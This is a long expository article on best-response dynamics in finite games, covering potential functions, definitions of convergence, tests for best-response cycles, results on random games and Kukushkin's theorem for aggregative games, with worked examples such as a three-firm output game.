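# Convergence of best-response dynamics in games without a potential function

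## Best responses, equilibria and potential functions

Best-response dynamics is a family of rules under which each player in a game switches to the choice with the highest payoff against what the others are doing, and does so again when the others change. Economists also call the process Cournot tâtonnement, after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described two producers adjusting their output to each other in turn. A player who follows such a rule needs no foresight and no knowledge of anyone else's payoffs. Play may never settle, but a short proof shows that it must in games with a potential function, provided that players move one at a time and have finitely many choices. In other games, whether play settles depends on the game, the order of moves and the definition of settling.

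A game consists of a list of players and, for each player, a set of choices and a payoff function. A profile s is a combination of one choice per player, and player i's payoff function uᵢ assigns a number uᵢ(s) to every profile. A game is finite if it has finitely many players and choices. A choice is a best response for player i if no other choice gives i a higher payoff while the other players' choices stay fixed. A player may have several best responses. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player is playing a best response.

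A small game from *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (Swenson, Murray and Kar, 2017) illustrates most of what follows. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both (A,A) and (B,B) are pure equilibria, meaning that neither player randomises, and both players prefer (B,B). A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each choice, and the player then cares about the expected payoff. If player 2 picks B with probability q, player 1 expects 1 − q from A and 2q from B, and these are equal at q = 1/3. The game therefore has a third, mixed equilibrium in which each player picks B with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of 2/3. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix, but many finite games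 have no pure equilibrium.

### Three ways to run the dynamics

In sequential best-response dynamics, one player at a time switches to a best response. A player already playing a best response does not switch, even if another choice would give the same payoff. If the game above starts at (A,B), the order of moves determines which equilibrium it reaches. Play stops at (B,B) if player 1 moves first and at (A,A) if player 2 moves first.

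In simultaneous best-response dynamics, all players switch at once, each to a best response to the others' previous choices. From (A,B), player 1 switches to B and player 2 to A, which gives (B,A). The next round takes them back to (A,B), and the cycle repeats forever. Large games also cycle this way. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, studied two-player games in which both players receive the same payoff, drawn at random for each profile. They proved that, when each player has enough choices, simultaneous play almost surely falls into a cycle of two profiles, and that with 95% probability it does so within about ten rounds. If the cycle alternates between (a,b) and (a′,b′), then the crossed profiles (a,b′) and (a′,b) are both equilibria, just as in the small game. In their simulations with three or more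 players, by contrast, the share of runs that reached an equilibrium approached one as the number of choices grew.

Continuous-time best-response dynamics works on mixed strategies, which drift towards current best responses:

dx/dt ∈ BR(x) − x

Here x is the profile of mixed strategies and BR(x) is the set of best responses to it. The rule uses "∈" instead of "=" because there may be more than one best response. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) derives the rule from a large population in which a small fraction of members revise their choices at each moment, and credits the idea to Gilboa and Matsui. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose B. If play starts again from (A,B), x₁ rises as 1 − e⁻ᵗ and x₂ falls as e⁻ᵗ. At t ≈ 0.41, x₁ reaches 1/3 while x₂ is still 2/3. From then on B is the best response for both players, and play approaches (B,B).

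If player 1 instead begins at A and player 2 at fifty-fifty, both probabilities reach 1/3 at the same instant, and play arrives at the mixed equilibrium. It can stay there for any length of time and then leave for either pure equilibrium, so the equation no longer determines the path. Only starting points on a thin curve lead to the mixed equilibrium. Swenson and colleagues proved that in almost every game with a potential, continuous-time play likewise goes to a pure equilibrium from almost every start.

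### Potential functions

A potential is a single function P of the strategy profile that captures every player's incentives. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the idea its standard form in 1996. Definitions differ in how closely changes in P must match changes in the players' payoffs.

P is an exact potential if uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = P(t) − P(s) whenever a single player i changes the profile from s to t. In the game above, the shared payoff is an exact potential.

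A function P on strategy profiles is an ordinal potential if it rises whenever a single player's change of strategy raises that player's payoff, though the two increases may differ in size. Many authors call this a generalised ordinal potential and reserve "ordinal potential" for a function that rises if and only if the payoff of the player who moves rises.

A function P on strategy profiles is a best-response potential if, for each player and any fixed choices by the others, the player's choices that maximise P are exactly that player's best responses. Mark Voorneveld introduced this notion.

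An exact potential also satisfies the other two definitions. Neither of those two implies the other, as two small games show.

In the first game, the payoffs are 1, 0 at (A,A); 2, 0 at (B,A); 0, 1 at (B,B); and 2, 0 at (A,B). Best-response play goes from (A,A) to (B,A) to (B,B) to (A,B) and stops, so a function with values 0, 1, 2 and 3 along that path is a generalized ordinal potential. But when player 1 picks A, player 2 earns 0 either way, so both choices are best responses. A best-response potential would therefore need equal values at (A,A) and (A,B), which is impossible because it must also increase at each step of the path between them.

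The other game is an instance of a two-player example in Milchtaich (1996), *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*. Each player picks one of three facilities. Player 1 earns 3 at facility 1 if alone there and 0 if player 2 is there too, 2 at facility 2, and 1 at facility 3. Player 2's payoffs are the same with facilities 1 and 2 exchanged. Write player 1's facility first and suppose play starts at (3,2). Player 1 joins player 2 at facility 2, player 2 leaves for facility 3, and player 1 switches to facility 1. Player 2 then joins player 1 there, player 1 returns to facility 3, and player 2 returns to facility 2, which completes a cycle. Each move improves the mover's payoff, but not all are best responses. The game therefore has no ordinal potential, since one would have to increase at every step of the cycle. It does have a best-response potential, the function that equals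 3 at the equilibria (1,2) and (2,1), 1 at (1,3) and (3,2), and 0 elsewhere. Play therefore converges if players make only best-response moves, but may cycle if they accept any improvement.

In a finite game with an ordinal potential P, best-response play in which players move one at a time must stop at a pure equilibrium. A player moves only if the current choice is not a best response, so each move raises the mover's payoff and hence P. No profile can therefore occur twice, and since there are finitely many profiles, play must stop. It can stop only at a profile where no player has a better choice, which is a pure equilibrium. The same argument works for a best-response potential, because each move replaces a choice that does not maximise P, given the others' choices, with one that does, so P still rises.

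The proof fails if players have infinitely many choices, since P can then rise forever by smaller and smaller amounts. Kukushkin (2014), in *Cournot tatonnement and potentials*, gives a two-player example in which each player picks either a number between 0 and 1 or the number 2. Against any x below 1, the number halfway between x and 1 and the number 2 are both best responses. If both players always choose the halfway number, their choices rise through 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on towards (1,1). At (1,1) the only best response is 2, so the limit of their play is not an equilibrium, although a potential rose at every step.

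### What "without a potential" means

Conversely, if every sequential best-response path in a finite game ends, then some function rises with every best-response move. Let P(s) be minus the length of the longest path that starts at s. If a move leads from s to t, adding it to the start of any path from t gives a path from s that is one step longer, so P(t) is at least P(s) + 1. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, uses this construction to prove that three properties of a finite game are equivalent: best-response play has no cycles, every best-response path ends, and some function rises along every such path. Kukushkin uses an ordering of the profiles instead of a numerical function, which is equivalent in a finite game.

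So, strictly speaking, every finite game in which sequential play always stops has a ranking of strategy profiles that rises with every move. But constructing this ranking requires tracing every path of play, which already shows whether play stops. In the small game, the construction gives 0 to both equilibria and −1 to the other two profiles, which is less information than the payoff table gives. Here, "without a potential" means that no potential can be read off the payoffs before tracing the paths.

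One can sometimes rule out cycles without writing down a potential function. Milchtaich's 1996 paper does so for games in which each player chooses one of two facilities and dislikes crowding, to a degree that varies from player to player. Suppose play did cycle, and consider the moment when facility 2 is fullest. The player who has just moved there from facility 1 prefers it even at that level of crowding. At every other moment of the cycle, facility 2 is no fuller and facility 1 is no emptier, so this player never has a reason to move back. But anyone who moves during a cycle must eventually move back, so no cycle exists.

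Other games have no such ranking. One example keeps player 1's payoffs from the small game and gives player 2 their negatives, so player 1 gains from a match and player 2 loses the same amount. From (A,A), player 2 moves to B, player 1 follows, player 2 moves back to A, and player 1 follows again, which returns them to (A,A). This best-response cycle passes through all four profiles, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Its only equilibrium is again the mixed one in which each player picks B a third of the time.

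### What it means to converge

Researchers use "converge" for several different things, and results that look contradictory often concern different ones.

Convergence in the strongest sense means that after some date the players choose the same profile in every round. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, note that in fictitious play, where each player best-responds to the observed frequencies of the others' past choices, such a profile must be a Nash equilibrium. The game with opposed payoffs has no pure equilibrium, so play cannot converge in this sense there.

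A weaker claim is that mixed strategies, or the frequencies of past choices, come ever closer to the set of equilibria. The frequencies can converge in this sense while actual play goes badly. If the 2s in the small game are changed to 1s, the mixed equilibrium is fifty-fifty. If the players then alternate between (A,B) and (B,A), each chooses A about half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they earn 0 in every round, whereas independent coin flips would earn them 1/2 on average. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* cites this kind of example, due to Fudenberg and Kreps, as a reason to distrust the criterion. Fudenberg and Kreps object that the players' actual choices do not converge, that their actions become correlated although they choose independently, and that this correlation causes difficulties for the criterion when there are more than two players. They propose instead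 that the players' intended behaviour should converge, meaning the probabilities with which they actually choose in each round.

A player's frequencies can also approach the set of equilibrium strategies without converging to any one point in it. Suppose player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks one of three columns, and player 2 pays player 1 the amounts 1, 0 and 1/4 in the top row and 0, 1 and 1/4 in the bottom row. Player 1 can secure 1/4 on average by playing the top row with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, and all these mixtures are equilibrium strategies. In *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, Moon (2026) proved that in games like this, without strictly dominated choices, a player's frequencies under fictitious play approach the equilibrium set but never converge to a point in it if they start outside the set. This holds however the players break ties.

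Finally, payoffs may approach their equilibrium values even when strategies do not approach an equilibrium. In the opposed-payoff game, suppose player 1 always picks A and player 2 picks B a third of the time. Player 1 earns the equilibrium payoff of 2/3 on average, but player 2 could reduce that loss to zero by always picking B. The distinction matters in stochastic games, where choices also affect which game comes next. One result in *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) bounds only how far payoffs end up from the equilibrium value in each state, and showing that strategies converge takes a separate argument.

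### Questions to put to a game

The order of moves can affect whether play converges even when a potential exists, as simultaneous play in the small game shows. When players move one at a time, a random order is safer than a fixed one. If every profile has a best-response path to a pure equilibrium, Milchtaich's 1996 paper shows that a random order reaches one with probability one, even in games where a particular order would cycle. This condition is common. According to *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026), as the number of choices per player grows, several such adaptive rules reach equilibrium in all but a vanishing fraction of the generic games that have a pure one. The lack of a potential is therefore not in itself a reason to expect endless cycling.

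If a game has no pure equilibrium, play can converge only if players may mix or respond to averages of past play, which brings in weaker meanings of convergence. Frequencies that approach a mixture are of little use to someone who needs a single decision, such as a price or a route. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) also warns that convergence proofs for continuous time generally do not carry over to players who move in rounds, although they do for fictitious play in one-shot zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

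The structure of the payoffs determines which convergence proofs are available. A proof may use the fact that players respond only to the sum of the others' choices, that influence runs one way along a network, or that interests are exactly opposed or exactly shared. Such structure can replace a potential function in the proof, as the dislike of crowding did for two facilities.

A proof that play stops may be of little practical use if stopping takes too long. The stopping proof above bounds the number of moves only by the number of profiles, as Yildiz (2024) also notes in *Potential Games*, and thirty players with two choices each have more than a billion profiles. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) constructs games in which all players receive the same payoff, yet best-response play can take exponentially many steps from some starting points. By contrast,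 Swenson and colleagues proved that continuous-time play in potential games approaches equilibrium at an exponential rate from almost every start. Here "exponential" means fast, because the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor in each unit of time.

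## Testing a finite game for best-response cycles

The payoff table of a finite game is enough to check whether sequential best-response play must stop, and where. The check uses the best-response graph, which has one point for each profile. An arrow runs from profile s to profile t if a single player can raise their payoff by switching to a best response that turns s into t.

To draw the graph, go through every combination of the other players' choices for each player. For each combination, find the player's best response and draw an arrow to it from each choice that gives the player a lower payoff. A game with ten players and two choices each has 5,120 such combinations in total. The profiles without an outgoing arrow are the pure equilibria.

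Two searches of the graph then classify the game. One looks for cycles by deleting the equilibria, then repeatedly deleting any profile whose arrows all lead to deleted profiles, until no more can be deleted. If no profile remains, the game is acyclic, and play stops at an equilibrium whatever the order of moves, as long as every player who wants to move eventually gets a turn. If some profiles remain, each has an arrow to another that remains, so following these arrows must eventually lead back to a profile already visited.

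The other search starts by marking the equilibria, then repeatedly marks every profile that has a best-response move to a marked one, until it finds no more. If this marks every profile, the game is weakly acyclic, which means that from any starting point some sequence of best-response moves leads to an equilibrium. No such sequence exists from an unmarked profile. Every acyclic game is weakly acyclic, but a weakly acyclic game may contain cycles that play can leave. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, credit H. Peyton Young with bringing weak acyclicity into the study of game dynamics in 1993.

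### A game with both an equilibrium and a cycle

In the two-player game below, a player earns 1 for a best response and 0 for anything else. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **r2** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **r3** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 2's best responses to r1, r2 and r3 are c1, c2 and c3. Player 1's best responses to c1, c2 and c3 are r1, r3 and r2. The only cell where both players are best-responding is (r1,c1), which is also the only cell where both earn 1, so it is the only pure equilibrium. Among r2, r3, c2 and c3, player 2 wants the row and column numbers to match and player 1 wants them to differ. From (r2,c2), player 1 moves to r3, player 2 moves to c3, player 1 moves back to r2 and player 2 moves back to c2, which completes a best-response cycle.

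The backward search marks (r1,c1) and the four profiles that share its row or column, and then stops. The four profiles of the cycle stay unmarked, so the game is not even weakly acyclic.

From the profiles that share a row or column with the equilibrium, the outcome depends on who moves first. At (r1,c3), for example, neither player is playing a best response. If player 2 moves first, play goes to (r1,c1) and stops. If player 1 moves first, play goes to (r2,c3), which lies on the cycle, and stays on the cycle. If both move at once, play cycles through (r2,c1), (r1,c2) and (r3,c1) and back to (r1,c3), and both players earn 0 in every round. Simultaneous play in this game converges only if it starts at the equilibrium.

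In *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) call a set of profiles like this cycle a trap, because play can go from any profile in the set to any other but can never leave. In a two-player game with unique best responses, every cycle is a trap. Whoever moved last is already playing a best response, so only the other player can want to move, and that player has only one best response. The first move therefore fixes the rest of the path, and such a game is weakly acyclic only if it is acyclic.

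Two-player games like these can be tested with a smaller diagram. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, draw one point per choice instead of one per profile, with an arrow from each choice to the other player's best response. In the example, r1 and c1 point at each other, which indicates an equilibrium, and the remaining arrows form the cycle r2 → c2 → r3 → c3 → r2. For a game with a hundred choices per player, the diagram has 200 points instead of 10,000.

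With three players, play may be able to leave a best-response cycle if the players move in a different order. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each player chooses 1 or 2 and the only pure equilibrium is (1,2,1). Suppose play starts at (1,1,1) and the players take turns in the order 1, 2, 3. Player 1 switches to 2 and stays there, while players 2 and 3 keep switching, so play cycles forever through (2,1,1), (2,2,1), (2,2,2) and (2,1,2). At (2,2,1), player 1 would gain by switching back to 1, which would reach the equilibrium. But play reaches (2,2,1) when player 2 moves, so player 3 goes next and switches to 2. Player 1 gets a turn only at (2,1,1) and (2,2,2), where staying at 2 is best.

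If the player who moves is instead drawn at random each time, player 1 gets a turn before player 3 on half of all visits to (2,2,1), and play eventually stops. The game is weakly acyclic but not acyclic.

### Random order and inertia

Milchtaich showed that a random order of moves leads to an equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game. The same is true under inertia, where all players may move in the same round but each keeps the old choice with some fixed probability.

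The proof is nearly the same for random order and for inertia. From every profile, some path of at most L best-response moves leads to an equilibrium. Under a random order with n players, the next player on the path is chosen with probability 1/n each turn, so play follows the whole path with probability at least (1/n)ᴸ. (If a player has several best responses, each must have a positive chance.) Under inertia, every round has a positive chance that only the next player on the path moves. Either way, for some ε > 0, play from any profile reaches an equilibrium within L rounds with probability at least ε. The chance that it has not done so after m stretches of L rounds is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows. At an equilibrium, no player has a reason to move. Johnston and colleagues attribute the result for best responses with inertia to Young's 2004 work; in 1993 Young had proved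 it for a related rule in which players remember a limited stretch of past play.

Inertia also ends the swapping between (A,B) and (B,A) in the small coordination game, because eventually only one player switches, and the players then match.

Neither a random order of moves nor inertia gets play out of a trap. In the three-by-three game, play that starts on the cycle stays there under both. From (r1,c3), a random order takes play to the equilibrium half the time and into the cycle the other half. Inertia gives the same odds if each player reconsiders with probability 1/2.

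The two players could escape the cycle by sometimes making moves that are not best responses. Suppose a player who is playing a best response keeps it, and anyone else picks one of the three choices at random. From (r2,c2), player 1 will eventually pick r1. Neither player is then playing a best response, so both pick at random and land on (r1,c1) with probability 1/9. If they miss, they get further chances, so they reach the equilibrium with probability 1.

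Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell considered rules under which a player's behaviour depends only on that player's own payoffs and the last profile. According to their theorem, as Johnston and colleagues state it, no such rule leads to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one when there are four or more players, or three players with at least three choices each.

The proof uses a game with a cycle on which exactly one player wants to move at each profile, and whose equilibrium is not on the cycle. If j is the player who wants to move at a profile v on the cycle, changing only j's payoffs can make v the only equilibrium. A rule that works in the changed game must keep every player at v once play is there. The other players cannot see j's payoffs, so they must also stay at v in the original game. The same holds at every profile on the cycle. If each player has two choices, the one player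 who can move can only move to the next profile on the cycle, so play never leaves it.

Limited memory is part of the obstacle. According to Johnston and colleagues, Hart and Mas-Colell also found rules that use the last two profiles and reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

### How common cycles are with two players

Researchers estimate how common cycles are by drawing payoffs at random. In the basic version, they draw every payoff independently from a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and every pattern of best responses is equally likely. Heinrich and colleagues cite a result that such a game has a pure equilibrium with probability about 63% (1 − 1/e) if it has many players, or if at least two players have many choices.

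Karelas and colleagues analysed five types of two-player game in which each player has n choices. Player 1's payoff table A consists of independent draws in every type, and the types differ only in player 2's table B. The cycle counts below include each pure equilibrium as a cycle of two choices that are best responses to each other.

| Type of game | Player 2's payoffs | Average number of pure equilibria | Average number of cycles, for large n | Length of longest cycle |
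|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Separate random draws | 1 | ½ log n | of order √n |
| Symmetric | What player 1 would earn in player 2's place | 2 − 1/n | ¾ log n | of order √n |
| Antisymmetric | Minus what player 1 would earn in player 2's place | 1 − 1/n | ½ log n | of order √n |
| Zero-sum | Minus player 1's payoff | (n!)²/(2n − 1)! | ½ log n | of order √n |
| Common-interest | Same as player 1's payoff | n²/(2n − 1) | about n/2 | 2 |

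For independent payoffs, the average number of best-response cycles is about ½ log n, which can be derived by counting the possible cycles. A cycle through ℓ choices of each player requires 2ℓ particular best responses, each of which occurs with probability 1/n. When ℓ is well below √n, there are about n²ˡ/ℓ possible cycles, so about 1/ℓ of them occur on average. Cycles with ℓ much larger than √n hardly ever occur, because there are far fewer than n²ˡ/ℓ possible ones. Summing 1/ℓ from ℓ = 1 to √n gives roughly log √n, or ½ log n. With a thousand choices per player, that is about 3.5 cycles, of which one on average is an equilibrium.

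Zero-sum games have about as many cycles but almost no pure equilibria. With ten choices per player, only about one random zero-sum game in 9,200 has a pure equilibrium, and the chance falls by a factor of about four with each additional choice per player. Sequential best-response play in a large random zero-sum game will therefore almost certainly cycle, although mixed strategies may still converge. In common-interest games the shared payoff is a potential, so the only cycles are the equilibria.

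The chance that play ends on a cycle depends on the number of cycles and on how many starting points lead to them. Heinrich and colleagues calculated this chance for games with independent payoffs and m choices per player. From a random start, play reaches a pure equilibrium with probability close to √(π/m), which is about 18% for a hundred choices and 6% for a thousand, and otherwise ends on a cycle. Most large games of this kind have a pure equilibrium, but best-response play usually doesn't reach one. Play ends on a cycle through two choices of each player about as often as at an equilibrium, and the same is true for each of the other short cycle lengths. Longer cycles are rarer, but more starting points lead to each one. Their formula for how long this takes implies that half of all runs have entered a cycle or an equilibrium after about 1.7√m moves, or about 53 moves with a thousand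 choices.

Random order does not change these odds. If the same player gets two turns in a row, the second changes nothing, so play visits the same profiles as under strict alternation but takes about twice as long.

Play reaches a pure equilibrium much more often if players accept any improvement instead of insisting on the best one. Ben Amiet, Andrea Collevecchio and Kais Hamza proved in 2021 that in large two-player games with independent payoffs, play under this rule very probably reaches a pure equilibrium whenever there is one. In the three-by-three game, raising player 1's payoff at (r1,c2) from 0 to 1/2 changes no best response, so best-response play still cannot leave the cycle. But at (r2,c2), player 1 now gains by switching to r1 as well as to r3, and if player 1 switches to r1, player 2 replies with c1 and play stops at the equilibrium (r1,c1).

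Convergence is also more likely when players have some common interest. Karelas and colleagues report a result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini for two-player games in which, at each profile, both players receive the same payoff with probability p and independent payoffs otherwise. For any fixed p above zero, the probability that best-response play reaches a pure equilibrium tends to one as the number of choices grows.

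### Whether cycles predict the failure of other learning rules

Few people follow best-response dynamics to the letter, so cycles would matter less if other ways of learning avoided them. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, tested this on 1,000 random two-player games with 20 choices per player. In each game they ran six learning rules from 100 random starting points. The rules were:

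- reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has paid well;
- fictitious play;
- replicator dynamics, a model from population biology in which choices that earn more than average spread;
- experience-weighted attraction, a blend of several rules that fits laboratory data well;
- a noisy version of experience-weighted attraction;
- a version in which players try to anticipate the opponent's next move.

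Their predictor is the number of choices per player that lie on best-response cycles, divided by the number that lie on cycles or at pure equilibria. In the three-by-three game it is 2/3, which happens to equal the chance that alternating play from a random start ends on the cycle.

When Pangallo and colleagues grouped games with the same cycles and equilibria, the predictor tracked how often each rule failed to converge, with a weighted R² above 0.75 for all six rules. The match was much looser for individual games than for averages. Some runs failed even in games without cycles. Fictitious play failed less often than predicted, because it can converge to mixed equilibria. The games that were hard also often differed from one rule to another.

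Much of the looseness in the match came from near-ties. A player whose best choice gives a payoff of 16 may choose one that gives 15, and that can break a cycle. When the researchers replaced every best-response payoff with 1 and all others with 0, as in the three-by-three game, the match became almost perfect for every rule except fictitious play. Runs that failed to converge usually wandered irregularly instead of following the best-response cycle. So a cycle in the graph suggests that other kinds of learning may not converge either, but it does not show what path they will take.

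Cycles become more common as games grow larger and more competitive. With ten choices per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games were acyclic. With 30 choices and independent payoffs, 84% had at least one cycle of more than two choices. That 84% consists of 36% with no pure equilibrium and 48% with both cycles and equilibria, like the three-by-three game.

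### Three or more players

With more than two players, the order of moves can largely determine whether best-response play reaches a pure equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues compared a fixed rotation with a random order in games with independent random payoffs. Let q be the number of combinations of choices available to the opponents of the player with the most choices. They proved that under a fixed rotation among n players, play reaches a pure equilibrium with probability at most 6n√(log q)/√q. For thirty players with two choices each, that bound is about 3.5%, although roughly 63% of such games have a pure equilibrium.

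A fixed rotation does badly because play starts to repeat. When a player faces the same combination of the others' choices a second time, that player makes the same choice as before, and the next player to move is also the same as before, so play repeats from then on. This typically happens after on the order of √q rounds. Until then, each move has only about a 1/q chance of reaching an equilibrium, so the overall chance is of order 1/√q, up to factors that grow much more slowly. Under a random order, a different player may move the second time and take play off the cycle.

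Random order gives very different results. Amiet and colleagues studied games with many players and two choices each, and drew the next mover at random from those who could gain by switching. Their results imply that, in games with a pure equilibrium, the probability that play reaches one tends to 1 as the number of players grows. Heinrich and colleagues simulated 10,000 games for each combination of players and choices they tried. With three or more players, random order reached an equilibrium in close to 63% of games, nearly all the games that had one, even with few players and choices.

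Some schedules fall between the two extremes and repeat a random sequence of turns forever. In tests on three-player games, longer sequences led to equilibrium more often, but the runs that reached it took more moves on average. Whoever sets the order of moves therefore trades reliability against speed.

Most random-game results assume that ties never occur, but payoffs written by hand often contain them. Amiet and colleagues allowed ties and found that they create equilibria. If two payoffs coincide with probability α, a game with N players and two choices each has around (1 + α)ᴺ pure equilibria. For example, if every payoff is 1 or −1 with equal probability, α is 1/2 and a game with 15 players has about 440 equilibria on average. Random-order play still reaches an equilibrium with high probability if α is below 0.68. From a given starting point, play can reach every equilibrium if α is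 below 1/2, but not if α is larger.

Johnston and colleagues explained why best-response play in random order so often reaches a pure equilibrium in games without ties. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best-response moves can lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium, which is a stronger property than weak acyclicity. They proved that, among games with a pure equilibrium and many players relative to the number of choices, the share that is not connected shrinks exponentially as players are added. In such a game, many best-response moves lead into and out of a typical profile, so there are many routes to each equilibrium. A planner who controls the order of moves in a connected game can steer play from any non-equilibrium profile to any pure equilibrium.

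Acyclic games are very rare among random games with many players. If the choices of all but two players are fixed, and those two have two choices each, their four profiles form a cycle with probability 1/8, because 2 of the 16 possible patterns of arrows go round in a circle. With ten players who have two choices each, there are 256 ways to fix the other eight players' choices, and the resulting sets of four profiles are independent. The chance that none contains a cycle is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. For a game with many players, the informative search is therefore the backward search, which tests whether play can leave the cycles.

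When the number of players is fixed at three or more and the number of choices grows, a small share of games remains unconnected. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* gives that share, among games with a pure equilibrium, as about 1.3% for three players and 0.002% for four. These games have an equilibrium that play can reach from only a few profiles. With two players, the connected share tends to zero as the number of choices grows.

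All these proportions give equal weight to every pattern of preferences, but real games need not be distributed that way. As Johnston and colleagues point out, potential games make up almost none of the total under this weighting, yet they are a natural model of traffic and other congestion. The proportions are most useful when nothing is known about a game's payoffs.

Testing a game for best-response cycles does not show how quickly play converges. Johnston and colleagues expect the number of rounds needed under best responses with inertia to grow exponentially with the number of players. A random game without ties has one pure equilibrium on average, however many profiles there are, and best-response moves have no general tendency to move play towards it.

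## Finite games in which players respond to the sum of others' choices

In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and the sum of the others' choices. Ten firms that each choose an output from 0 to 19 have about ten trillion profiles, too many to search for best-response cycles. If the game is aggregative, however, a list of 172 best responses per firm, one for each possible total of the others' output, fully describes best-response play. In many aggregative games, showing that best responses always rise or always fall with the total is enough to prove that sequential best-response play stops.

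Kukushkin (2004) proved the main result in *Best response dynamics in finite games with additive aggregation*. Suppose a game is finite, every choice is a number, each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and the sum of the others' choices, and one of three "single crossing" conditions holds. Then every sequential best-response path leads to a pure equilibrium.

Two of the three conditions cover strategic complements, where players want to do more when others do more, and strategic substitutes, where they want to do less. Let U(x, T) be a player's payoff from choosing x when the others' choices sum to T, and let x′ be any choice higher than x.

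- **Complements:** if U(x′, T) ≥ U(x, T), then U(x′, T′) ≥ U(x, T′) for every higher total T′.
- **Substitutes:** if U(x′, T) ≥ U(x, T), then U(x′, T′) > U(x, T′) for every lower total T′.

Under the first condition, a higher choice that is at least as good as a lower one stays at least as good when the others do more. Under the second, the substitutes condition, such a choice becomes strictly better than the lower one when the others do less. The conditions are called "single crossing" because the payoff difference between the two choices changes sign at most once as the total rises. The substitutes condition implies that every best response to a smaller total is at least as high as every best response to a larger one, and the proof uses only this property.

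All players must satisfy the same condition. In the game with opposed payoffs from the first section, player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ. With A as 0 and B as 1, player 1's best response rises with player 2's choice, but player 2's best response falls with player 1's choice, and best-response dynamics cycle.

With two players, the sum of the others' choices is the other player's choice. The theorem therefore covers any finite two-player game with unique best responses if the choices can be numbered so that both players' best responses rise with the other's choice, or both fall. The three-by-three game in the previous section has no such numbering, since it has a best-response cycle.

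### Three firms

Suppose three firms each produce 0, 1, 2 or 3 units. If total output is Q, a firm that produces q units earns q(30.5 − Q²). Its best responses are:

| Others' total output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best response** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gain from producing more shrinks as the others produce more, so the substitutes condition holds. If the firms start at (0,0,0) and move in turn, firm 1 picks 3, firm 2 picks 1, firm 3 picks 1, and firm 1 then cuts its output to 2. At (2,1,1) no firm wants to change. The other two equilibria are (1,2,1) and (1,1,2). In each equilibrium the firm with two units earns 29 and the others earn 14.5 each, so the order of moves determines which firm gets the larger share.

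### A function that rises with every best response

If the price fell linearly with total output Q, the game would have an exact potential. With a price of a − bQ and costs Cᵢ, firm i earns xᵢ(a − bQ) − Cᵢ(xᵢ). The other firms' outputs affect this only through the term −bxᵢTᵢ, where Tᵢ is their total. The product xᵢxⱼ has the same weight −b in the payoffs of firms i and j, so a single sum over all pairs of firms accounts for the interaction terms in both payoffs.

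In the three-firm example the others' total enters through Q², so this does not work directly. It does work if each payoff is replaced by a simpler one that has the same best responses:

vᵢ = Fᵢ(xᵢ) − xᵢTᵢ

Suppose first that choices are continuous and that player i's best-response function falls steadily. Let Fᵢ be the integral of its inverse, so that the slope of Fᵢ at x is the total against which x is the best response. The slope of vᵢ in the player's own choice is then that total minus Tᵢ. It is positive when xᵢ is below the best response to Tᵢ and negative when xᵢ is above it, so vᵢ peaks exactly at the best response. The function

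P = Σᵢ Fᵢ(xᵢ) − Σ xᵢxⱼ (the second sum taken over pairs of players)

changes by exactly the change in vᵢ when player i moves. Every best-response move raises vᵢ, and therefore P.

When choices are whole numbers and best responses are unique, the inverse becomes a list of thresholds. Let θᵢ(k) be one half more than the largest total of the others' choices to which player i's best response is at least k. If there is no such total, let θᵢ(k) be −1/2. Then Fᵢ(x) is the sum of θᵢ(1) to θᵢ(x). Raising player i's choice from k − 1 to k changes vᵢ by θᵢ(k) − Tᵢ, which is positive exactly when the best response to Tᵢ is at least k.

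In the three-firm example, the thresholds are 4.5, 2.5 and 1.5, so F is 0, 4.5, 7 and 8.5 for outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table lists P along the path above. Its last column is q₁q₂q₃(30.5 − Q²), a function discussed below.

| Profile | P | Product function |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (3,0,0) | 8.5 | 0 |
| (3,1,0) | 10 | 0 |
| (3,1,1) | 10.5 | 16.5 |
| (2,1,1) | 11 | 29 |

P equals 11 at the three equilibria and at most 10.5 everywhere else.

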